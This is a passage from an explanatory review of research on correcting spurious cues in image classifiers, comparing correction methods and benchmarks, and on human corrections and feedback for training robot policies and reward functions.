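The choice of interpreter made a large difference in Koebler and colleagues' method. On the knee X-rays, GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the regions that contained part of a hospital tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. GPT-5 rejected all of them, for a gain of 20 points, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 42%, for a gain of nine. Recognising a letter at the edge of an X-ray is easy, however, and Koebler and colleagues did not expect GPT-4o to judge which parts of the knee mattered. Lee and colleagues also warn that CLIP has limited coverage of medical and scientific images, where expert descriptions would be most valuable.

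Interpreting models also take shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about real images with misleading cues, such as a person carrying ski poles but walking. All 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although they answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. GPT-4o's score of 15% is expected because the questions came from its own errors, but models from other companies also failed. In a separate run, telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious cues raised its score from 16% to 42%. Newer models may do better, but researchers are still working on the problem (*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

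The greatest danger is that the interpreter and the classifier share a fault. In the ImageNet study, one CLIP model supplied the classifier's features and matched the users' phrases to images. If the model associates cars with roads, it may fail to match the phrase "car" to a car in a showroom, and the retraining would then treat that picture as an ordinary image of a sliding door. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the study with a different interpreter, so their results do not show how often this happens.

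## What happens when correction methods are tested on the same data?

Researchers who propose a correction method usually choose the datasets and tune the rival methods themselves, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Delzer and Bender instead applied five methods to the same trained networks and the same images. Larger benchmarks compare many more methods, and in several, ordinary training does about as well as the alternatives.

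### Ten examples per rare group

Delzer and Bender used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known spurious cue.

| Dataset | Question | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of an added watermark |
| Blond | Does the person have blond hair? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
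| Follicles | Has the rat follicle begun to grow? | Size of the follicle |

They made two sets of 1,000 images from each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version of Smiling, 490 of the 500 smiling faces have a bold watermark and 490 of the 500 unsmiling faces have a faint one, which leaves two rare groups of ten. In the asymmetric version, the unsmiling faces are split evenly between bold and faint watermarks, so only one group is rare. Eight images from each rare group went into training and two into validation. Follicles was too small to divide this way, so they used the whole dataset unchanged.

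On symmetric Squares, an uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images but had an average group accuracy of only 51.1% on the test images. Delzer and Bender tried to correct this network and the uncorrected networks for the other datasets with Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation and two versions of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

### Removing a cue inside the network

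Both versions of ClArC start by finding the direction in which the spurious cue shifts the network's internal features. One way is to take examples from a single class, average the features separately for those with and without the cue, and subtract the second average from the first. In the two-cue bird model, landbirds on water have features (−1, 1) and landbirds on land have (−1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which becomes v = (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Comparing waterbirds on water with landbirds on land would instead give a direction that mixes background with shape.

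Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) gives every example the same value along this direction:

a′ = a − v[v · (a − z)]

Here a contains the example's features, and z is their average over examples without the cue. If z is (−1, −1), the projection makes every bird appear to be on land. A perfect fit then requires w₁ − w₂ = 1 for waterbirds and −w₁ − w₂ = −1 for landbirds, and only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both. The old weights (0.5, 0.5) would give every waterbird a score of 0, so in this example an engineer also has to fine-tune the layers after the projection.

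Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the features alone and fine-tunes the network with a penalty:

L + λ(v · ∇ₐf)²

The term ∇ₐf measures how the output f changes with each internal feature. In the bird model it is (w₁, w₂), so the penalty is λw₂², the same as when a person marks the background as irrelevant. Unlike a mark on an image, a direction can also represent a cue that has no particular location, such as a colour cast. But Delzer and Bender had to estimate the direction v from as few as eight images of a rare group. If those images happen to share something relevant to the answer, the correction also suppresses part of the valid cue.

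### Which method did best?

The table gives average group accuracy on the test images when the methods that need group labels had perfect ones.

| Setting | No correction | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
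| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
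| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | **84.1%** | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation came first in six of the nine settings and second in two more. In worst-group accuracy, it came first in only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it gained nothing on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic or what their labels should be.

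A method that creates new examples has an advantage when groups are this small. In most settings, Deep Feature Reweighting had only 32 images to fit the last layer with. They came from the training set, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, it had 372 images, the network classified 81.6% of them correctly, and average group accuracy rose by ten points. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended using images that the network has not been trained on, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same data. Group DRO had the same problem, because they applied it to networks that had usually already fitted the training images.

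This test was not fully independent, because Delzer and Bender also co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the 2025 paper that developed the winning method. The two papers report identical scores for that method in the five settings they share, so these probably come from the same runs. But the scores for Deep Feature Reweighting differ. On Follicles it reached 73.3% in the 2025 paper and 82.7% in the later one, which cuts the winner's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. With only about 150 test images, the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

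### When a program has to find the groups

Four of the five methods need group labels. To see what happens without them, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then judges whether each cluster reflects a shortcut. In Smiling, for instance, one cluster might contain heatmaps that highlight the mouth and another, heatmaps that highlight the watermark.

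The automatic grouping almost never worked. Delzer and Bender usually had to try many settings and then outline the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. The resulting labels were nearly perfect for Squares. For symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images they assigned to one rare group had the right label. They got no usable labels for Blond, where the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar across a few of the images obscured the pattern they wanted. The background colour and the black bar may have been spurious cues that nobody had planned, in which case SpRAy found real problems that the researchers could not measure.

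They tested the four methods with these labels in five settings, which gives 20 results. Compared with perfect labels, average group accuracy fell in 14, rose in five and stayed the same in one. All of the results still beat the uncorrected network except RR-ClArC on Follicles, which fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was unaffected because it doesn't use group labels.

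### Why two validation images are not enough

Most correction methods have settings that an engineer must choose, such as the penalty weight λ or the layer in which to look for the cue. Engineers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If there are four groups and a rare one has only two validation images, classifying one more of those two correctly raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

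Suppose a badly corrected network gets half of all rare-group images right. A symmetric validation set contains four such images, so the network has a one-in-16 chance of getting them all right. If an engineer tries 20 networks like this and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. A well-corrected network that is right 90% of the time would do so only 66% of the time, so the engineer may well choose a badly corrected network over it.

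Delzer and Bender found that validation scores did not reliably identify the best version of a correction method. On Follicles, they used validation scores to choose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images, but computing the direction v differently would have given 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels on Smiling, the 20 versions of RR-ClArC with the best validation scores had widely varying test scores. One was almost as good as the best version with perfect labels, but the validation scores did not distinguish it from the others. RR-ClArC is especially prone to this problem because it has many settings to search, including values of λ from 0.1 to ten million. Group DRO had few settings to search and gave steadier results.

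Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation avoids the problem by using feedback accuracy, the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class really changed. A network that still relies on the watermark will produce edits that change only the watermark, and the teacher will reject them. This measure needs no rare examples, but the teacher has to make more judgements.

In many benchmarks, researchers still assume that the validation set has group labels, as *ProME* (2026) does. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that they could do without these labels by keeping the version with the highest accuracy on its worse class. Across six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. This method would not have helped Delzer and Bender,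 because in their symmetric validation sets, a network that relied entirely on the spurious cue would get 98 of the 100 images in each class right. Averaging the three worst groups, which *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends when there are many groups, would not help much either when there are only four.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

Delzer and Bender gave every method the same images but different supervision. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, an oracle network again stood in for the human teacher and judged four edits of every training and validation image, about 4,000 edits in most settings. The other methods used group labels for at most 1,000 images. If each judgement or label took five seconds, a human teacher would need 5.6 hours and a labeller at most 1.4 hours. The 2025 paper describes human teachers as impractical for experiments that need feedback on thousands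 of images.

The comparison therefore doesn't show which method makes the best use of a person's time, and a real teacher would make mistakes that the oracle does not. But the labeller has to know the spurious cue beforehand, while the teacher only has to recognise the right answer. A labeller who spent four hours discovering the cue would lose most of their advantage.

The study also covers only two-class image tasks, each with one intended cue, and one type of network, which was not pretrained. Delzer and Bender describe their results as practical trends, not an absolute ranking.

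### Benchmarks where ordinary training holds its own

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied models that learn from several sources of data and then face a new one. For example, a model might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then have to classify sketches. The study trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Average accuracy on the new sources was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for the best specialised method, and 65.5% for Group DRO with each source as a group. An expanded version in 2021 covered 14 methods and again found none that did much better than ordinary training.

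Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network than earlier studies, varied the training images at random and tuned the settings carefully. But the way settings are chosen can hide a real improvement, as it did on one of the seven datasets, which contains handwritten digits with colour as a spurious cue. When they chose settings using data from the training sources, every method scored about 52%. When they used data from the new source, ordinary training reached 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that work equally well in every source, reached 70.2%. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a better network, but they could not have identified it using only data from the training sources.

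Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that specialised methods helped with some kinds of shift. In one experiment, they balanced the training data either while the network learned its features or only while it learned its final classifier, as Deep Feature Reweighting does. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

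| What differs between training and use | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue stops matching the answer | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| One class was rare in training | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| A type of example was rare in training, whatever its class | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| A type of example was missing from training | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

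This fits the causes of failure described earlier, because rebalancing can reduce the weight a network puts on a spurious cue but can't supply information about conditions absent from the data. Yang and colleagues also warn against judging methods by worst-group accuracy alone. Models that scored higher on it tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for at least one class were wrong.

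More recent benchmarks give similar results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of data such as video and sound. Specialised methods brought only marginal gains overall, and no method was consistently best. One that did well at recognising actions in kitchen videos came last at diagnosing motor faults, though the best method for motor faults scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training overall. But when *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reversed a spurious correlation between digits and writing style, the best methods outperformed ordinary training by about 10%.

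### Why do the verdicts differ?

One reason is the amount of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports tests on coloured digits whose colours became misleading. With 500 training examples, the best specialised method scored 74.5% and ordinary training 69.0%, a gap of 5.5 points. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.5% and 90.0%, a gap of 1.5 points. A method that looks valuable on Delzer and Bender's 1,000 images could therefore add little on a dataset many times larger.

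The size of the rare groups can matter more than the size of the whole dataset, and it can change the ranking of the methods. Deep Feature Reweighting had the highest mean worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 training images, but it barely changed the results on symmetric Squares with eight images per rare group. The images must also represent the variety within the group. When Jo and colleagues changed the mix of images within the rare group of CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%.

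The methods also receive different information in different benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave their methods only the source of each image, without identifying the spurious cue. Delzer and Bender supplied either the exact value of the cue for each image or a teacher who knew the right answer. If a method without such help only matches ordinary training, that is weak evidence against human correction.

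Source labels can still be valuable when the correct answer for the same input depends on its source. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that standard training on pooled data is then not optimal, and that a model can do better if it also uses the source to make predictions. This is the opposite of training a model to ignore where an X-ray came from, so a person has to know whether the correct answer depends on the source.

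If people can label examples from the new conditions, training on those examples may work better than any of these methods. In the motor-fault test, a network trained on data from the new conditions scored 99.9%, more than 20 points above the best method that lacked such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

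### What would a fair test of human time need?

A fair test would give each form of correction the same number of human minutes, on the same data and with the same starting network. Researchers would assign participants to the forms at random and would not tell them the spurious cue. The minutes would include time spent learning the tool, looking for the fault, correcting it, and labelling any validation examples used to choose settings. For comparison, some participants would spend the same time giving ordinary labels to examples from the same source, and others would label examples from the new conditions if such data exist. The test set would need hundreds of examples from every group in the data, and no one would see it until all the choices had been made.

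The researchers would also have to vary the time allowed for correction, because the ranking of methods may change with it. Someone might find a cue and write one rule in 20 minutes, then gain nothing from another two hours, whereas an annotator could keep adding labels. Several people would have to work on each form of correction, since one perceptive or careless person could otherwise decide the result. The researchers would report computing time separately, because a method that saves an expert an hour may be worth a day of computation.

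Existing figures can't be combined to make such a comparison. In two hours, at speeds taken from three studies, a person could label about 2,700 handwritten digits, mark 39 film reviews or edit 24. But the studies involved different people doing different tasks, and recognising a digit is much easier than explaining a reviewer's opinion.

Some of the studies described earlier met parts of this standard. Khashabi and colleagues compared edits with new questions at equal cost, but they assumed one of the two prices. Lu and colleagues timed how long workers took to mark reviews, but not how long they took to edit them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues' experiment with adversarial questions came closest in design because it assigned workers at random. But it equalised the number of training questions, not the time spent, and all the workers wrote questions, so it could not show whether labels, marks,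 edits or rules are the best use of an hour of work.

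## Which corrections work for systems that act?

A robot's mistakes affect what it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one X-ray doesn't change which X-ray it sees next. If a robot's gripper closes a centimetre too high and tips a cup over, the robot has to deal with a fallen cup, which may not appear in any of its training examples. People can correct either the policy that chooses the robot's actions or the reward function it learns to maximise.

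### Why small errors compound

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it imitate a person's demonstrations. Suppose a robot trained this way has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step of a 100-step task. If it always returned immediately, it would spend an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off the path. But nobody demonstrated how to return, so it may never do so. In that case, the chance that it has left the path by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps off the path.

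*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) derives general limits on this extra cost. T is the number of steps, ε is the rate at which the policy's action differs from the expert's, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

| Training | Where ε is measured | Extra cost, at most | With T = 100 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
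| Plain imitation | Situations the expert reaches | T²ε | 100 |
| Expert labels the learner's own situations | Situations the learner reaches | uTε | 1 if u = 1 |

A limit of 100 guarantees nothing, because a robot that failed at every step would also have a cost of 100. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of 5, the lower limit becomes 5.

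The method behind the lower limit is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. An engineer trains a policy on demonstrations and runs it, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The engineer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) cites the change from quadratic to linear growth in error as the benefit of collecting feedback while a robot runs.

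The lower limit depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to recover easily from mistakes, which is impossible once a robot has dropped a glass. Some policy of the chosen type must match the expert across all the situations collected. These are more varied than the original demonstrations, so ε may be higher. If it were 3%, the limit would be 3 instead of 1. The training procedure must also do nearly as well over many rounds as the best single policy chosen afterwards, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks in general. The limit also applies only to the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last one.

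### Taking over or nudging

A person can't easily name the right motor command for a robot they aren't controlling, so robotics researchers usually let the person take over and record what they do. The person labels only the situations in which they choose to act, and once they take over, their actions rather than the robot's own policy determine which situations it reaches.

A gentler correction keeps the robot closer to its own path. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a robot arm with a handle that the operator pushes while the policy keeps running. The push adds a small adjustment to the robot's movement, and a second, much smaller network learns to make these adjustments using camera images and force-sensor readings.

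The robot had to tip up books lying flat on a shelf until they stood on their own, and fit a thin belt around two pulleys. The original policy had learned each task from 150 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues collected 50 episodes with each type of correction and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

| Correction used to train the second network | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 40% | 20% |
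| Full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Small adjustments | 100% | 70% |

Takeovers may have done worse because control changes hands abruptly. If the robot is pressing on a book at that moment, the operator is unlikely to match its force at once, so the recording contains an unintended jolt. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements. On the belt, however, the difference is only 14 successes compared with eight, which could be due to chance.

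Besides the small adjustments, the improvement depended on force readings and on how the corrections were used in training. Without force readings, the best policy scored 45 points lower on the books and 20 points lower on the belt. Averaged over all types of correction, retraining the original network on old and new data together lowered success by 2 points on the books and raised it by 5 on the belt, probably because the 150 demonstrations outweighed the corrections. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt.

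### Correcting part of a policy or retraining all of it

A correction can repair one failure and cause others. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on four tasks: moving a cube, pouring from a cup, turning a cup upright, and inserting a part into the housing of a power tool. They trained a policy for each task on only eight demonstrations, then chose four starting conditions in which it usually failed, three within the demonstrated area and one out of distribution. An operator used a virtual-reality controller to nudge the robot through ten runs from each starting condition.

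Their method leaves the original network unchanged and trains an add-on of about 10,000 parameters to reproduce the nudges. A second small network, called a gate, activates the add-on only when the current scene resembles one the operator corrected. For comparison, Welte and colleagues also updated the whole network using the same data. They trained both versions on some successful, uncorrected runs as well, and tested the effect of leaving those runs out.

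| Policy | Failures within the demonstrated area | Out-of-distribution failures | 30 ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Add-on | 85.8% | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Add-on, no successful runs | 80.0% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Whole network retrained | 90.8% | 95.0% | 57.5% |
| Whole network retrained, no successful runs | 90.8% | 87.5% | 36.7% |

Retraining the whole network fixed more of the chosen failures, but the add-on did better at ordinary positions. A developer who tested only the corrected cases would have chosen retraining, and retraining without the successful runs would have left the robot worse at its ordinary work than before. Without the gate, the add-on's success rate at ordinary positions was only 54.2%. The add-on took 30 minutes to train, against 53 for the whole network, and used less than a quarter of the memory.

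The add-on was less reliable than retraining when two corrections conflicted. In the cube task, two positions were close together but needed nudges in different directions. The add-on succeeded in all ten trials at one position but only three at the other, while the retrained network succeeded every time at both. With a shorter cup, the add-on poured successfully in only two of ten trials, while the retrained network succeeded in all ten. Local correction therefore seems best suited to near misses that are well separated, and less suited to a change in the object itself.

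### Should training include the parts that went well?

The successful runs helped because they showed the policy where no change was needed. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared training on whole corrected runs with training on only the parts where the operator was in control. A two-armed mobile robot had to fold a cardboard box and put a jacket on a hanger. It first learned from 393 demonstrations of the box task and 261 of the jacket task, which people recorded with handheld grippers and a headset, without a robot.

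An operator then corrected the robot during 60 successful runs per task. The researchers retrained the policy from scratch on all the data and repeated the process once. The figures below are average progress through the stages of each task over 20 trials per task, not success rates.

| Robot data added to the human demonstrations | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator's interventions | 47.3% | 69.8% |
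| Whole corrected runs | 50.7% | 79.8% |

Progress before any correction was 6.8%, so the interventions alone provided most of the improvement. Whole runs also contain more data, so this comparison doesn't show whether the successful parts help beyond adding data. After two rounds, a policy trained only on the whole corrected runs, without the original human demonstrations, reached 73.4%. But people could collect those runs only because the first policy already moved roughly as it should.

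Giving some parts of a run extra weight in training can be harmful. Xu and colleagues found that extra weight on the moments just after a correction began improved the policy, but including the moments just before it lowered success, since the robot was going wrong then.

The two studies also got different results from repeating the process. With each round, Liu and colleagues' robot got further through its task, which exposed later mistakes for the operator to correct. When Xu and colleagues updated their small network after every ten episodes, it became unstable and eventually failed every trial with the books, while training once on 50 episodes gave 100% success. They continued training the previous network at each update, which can make a network forget what it learned earlier, whereas Liu and colleagues retrained from scratch on all the data each time.

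### Early or late intervention

Operators usually step in once they see something going wrong, so their corrections often begin with a recovery, such as backing the gripper away from an object. A policy that imitates these corrections may start backing away when nothing is wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator a headset that displays the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement as coloured trails in the room, so the operator can take over before the mistake happens.

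The policy keeps producing plans during the takeover, although the robot doesn't carry them out. The researchers pair each rejected plan with the movement that the robot made instead from the same position, and train the policy to prefer the second:

L = −log σ(β[ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(corrected)])

Here ℓ measures how badly the policy reproduces a movement, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the policy reproduces both movements equally well. It falls to 0.13 if ℓ is 2 higher for the rejected movement than for the preferred one. Developers train language models on similar preferences (see "For language models, do examples or reasons carry over better to new situations?").

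This method's success rate averaged 70.3% across several tasks and amounts of training data, compared with 44.0% for imitating late corrections. With a larger pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. But these comparisons change both the timing of the corrections and the training objective. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in a further test, using five correction episodes per task and 25 trials of each policy. The mixed data contained two early episodes and three late ones.

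| Training objective and timing | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation, early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference, late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference, early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Preference, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

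Early timing made little difference when the policy imitated the corrections. It helped considerably with the preference objective, but imitating the mixed data worked almost as well. The preference objective also collapsed on mixed data, which suggests that the method is fragile. All the policies with the same timing learned from the same few recorded episodes, so some of the differences may come from what happened in those episodes.

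The evidence is clearer that early intervention reduces unnecessary recovery movements. In a separate test of successful runs, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many of these movements as those trained on late corrections, and the pattern held for both training objectives. This could matter where speed or wear is a concern, even if success rates are similar.

### Real people's corrections are often suboptimal

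DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert's actions are right. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption by asking eight people to supervise a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks. Participants controlled the robot for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored each action by its predicted future success, using value estimates from a separately trained policy.

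By this measure, the corrections were worse than both the trained policy's actions and human demonstrations. People tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, not reliably at its worst actions, so individual actions scored about the same whether or not someone intervened. Some corrections pulled the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Imitating both could leave the policy switching between them.

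Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore used corrections as hints in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Each action during a takeover earns a small bonus, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions. The bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer, so the robot keeps using those actions mainly if they lead to success.

The bonus creates a problem, because reinforcement learning also gives credit to earlier actions that lead to a reward. Suppose a bad grasp prompts a takeover, the bonus is 0.2, and each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by 1%. The bad grasp would then receive credit of 0.198, and the robot would learn to get into trouble. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of future reward:

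target for Q_task = r + γQ_task(next)

target for Q_bonus = r + b + γQ_task(next)

Here r is the ordinary reward, b is zero outside takeovers, and γ is 0.99 in this example. The policy learns from Q_bonus, but both formulas use Q_task to estimate future reward. The bonus therefore raises the value of the corrected action without raising the value of the mistake before it. With a single estimate instead, larger bonuses lowered the success rate.

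Four people then corrected simulated robots on two tasks, and this method outperformed five alternatives, including direct imitation of takeovers. On a real two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten trials. A method that combined imitation of the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 0% of the time on the bottle task and 30% on the pouring task.

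The findings also affect how far experiments with simulated people can be trusted. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their success with real people and with simulated ones. A simulated person who intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real people. One who reacted to single bad actions, as in earlier research, produced a ranking that matched less closely. The simulated corrections came from a policy that succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, to reflect the quality of real corrections.

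### How an answer narrows down the goal

A robot trained on human takeovers learns what to do in particular situations. In another building, the right movements may change even though the goal is the same. An engineer can instead learn a reward function from human feedback, then use it to train a policy for each new building.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare how much different kinds of feedback reveal about the goal. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the features might be the distance d in metres and the number of wet patches p that it crosses:

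reward = w₁d + w₂p

Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4), so that crossing a wet patch is as bad as travelling four extra metres. The engineer doesn't know these weights and has to infer them from feedback. If a person prefers one route to another, its reward must be at least as high:

w₁(d_preferred − d_rejected) + w₂(p_preferred − p_rejected) ≥ 0

For example, if a person prefers a dry 12-metre route to a 9-metre route with one wet patch, then 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. On a graph with axes w₁ and w₂, the line 3w₁ − w₂ = 0 passes through the origin, and the person's answer rules out every pair of weights on one side of it. With more than two features, the remaining region is called a half-space.

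The person then prefers the 9-metre route with a wet patch to a dry route of 15 metres, which gives −6w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The two answers show that a wet patch is as bad as three to six extra metres. Only the direction of (w₁, w₂) affects which route is best, and the directions consistent with both answers form a wedge of about 9 degrees out of 360. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the size of this wedge.

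Other kinds of feedback produce the same sort of condition.

| Feedback | Example | What it reveals about a wet patch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The person prefers 12 dry metres to 9 metres with one patch | At least as bad as 3 extra metres |
| Demonstration | The person goes 3 metres out of the way to avoid one patch, then crosses another to save 6 metres | As bad as 3 to 6 extra metres |
| Correction | The person replaces the robot's route of 10 metres and one patch with a dry route of 12 metres | At least as bad as 2 extra metres |
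| Stop signal | The person stops the robot when 5 metres and two patches lie ahead | Nothing about how it compares with distance, if both are undesirable |

### Why the best feedback depends on how much there is

Larian and colleagues tested these four kinds of feedback in a small simulated grid of squares with two features. A program that knew the true reward gave all the feedback and never made a mistake. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible goals, followed by comparisons, corrections and stop signals. The order was the same for every amount they tried from one to 20, although by 15 pieces, comparisons narrowed the range nearly as much as demonstrations.

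With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. A single demonstration is informative because it implies that each action was at least as good as every alternative available at that point. But demonstrations show only the best behaviour, so they don't show which of two bad routes is worse.

In the warehouse, a person can be asked to compare a 19-metre route with one patch and a 14-metre route with two, even if nobody would demonstrate either because a dry 12-metre route is available. A preference for the 14-metre route shows that a patch is no worse than five extra metres, which narrows the earlier range of three to six metres to three to five.

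Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always do at least as well as demonstrations, corrections or stop signals. Each of these amounts to a comparison between two courses of action, so a person who can compare any two courses can supply the same information. Comparisons do better if at least one reveals something that the other kind of feedback cannot. The order of the other three comes from the paper's example and may differ elsewhere.

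These results suggest that a person with limited time would do better to start with demonstrations and then use comparisons to settle what remains unclear. But Larian and colleagues count pieces of feedback rather than the time each takes, and driving a robot through a whole task usually takes longer than choosing between two recordings. If someone could make 15 comparisons in the time it takes to give one demonstration, the advantage of starting with demonstrations could disappear.

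The choice of comparisons also matters. In a second simulated world, where the main danger was lava, randomly chosen stop signals worked better than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### Why one environment may not be enough

Suppose warehouse A has only one wet patch, in a doorway that every route passes through. Every route then has p = 1, so a person can compare thousands of routes and reveal only that shorter ones are better. The weights (−1, −4) and (−1, 2) both fit every answer, although the second pair rewards the robot for crossing wet patches.

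A robot with the wrong weights would behave perfectly in warehouse A. In warehouse B, it would have to choose between a dry 12-metre route and a 9-metre route with one patch of water. It would score them −12 and −7 and drive through the water. One comparison between those two routes would rule out the wrong weights. The two-cue bird model had the same problem when every background matched its bird.

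Larian and colleagues prove the general result. If routes in one environment never differ along some direction of the feature space, but routes in another do, an engineer can change the weights along that direction without contradicting any possible feedback from the first environment. A large enough change will contradict feedback from the second. The researchers also sampled 200 small grid layouts and found that the range of goals still consistent with every possible optimal demonstration varied widely between layouts.

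Their method therefore starts by picking environments one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new conditions on the weights. It then picks the most informative feedback within those environments. The researchers generated 50 environments of each type and held out ten for testing. The method used four to 12 environments on average, depending on the type of environment and feedback. The learned rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in the held-out environments, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback usually led to behaviour further from optimal. The program had to be given the true reward and details of how every training environment worked. A human teacher would know neither so exactly, but could still correct a robot in different rooms.

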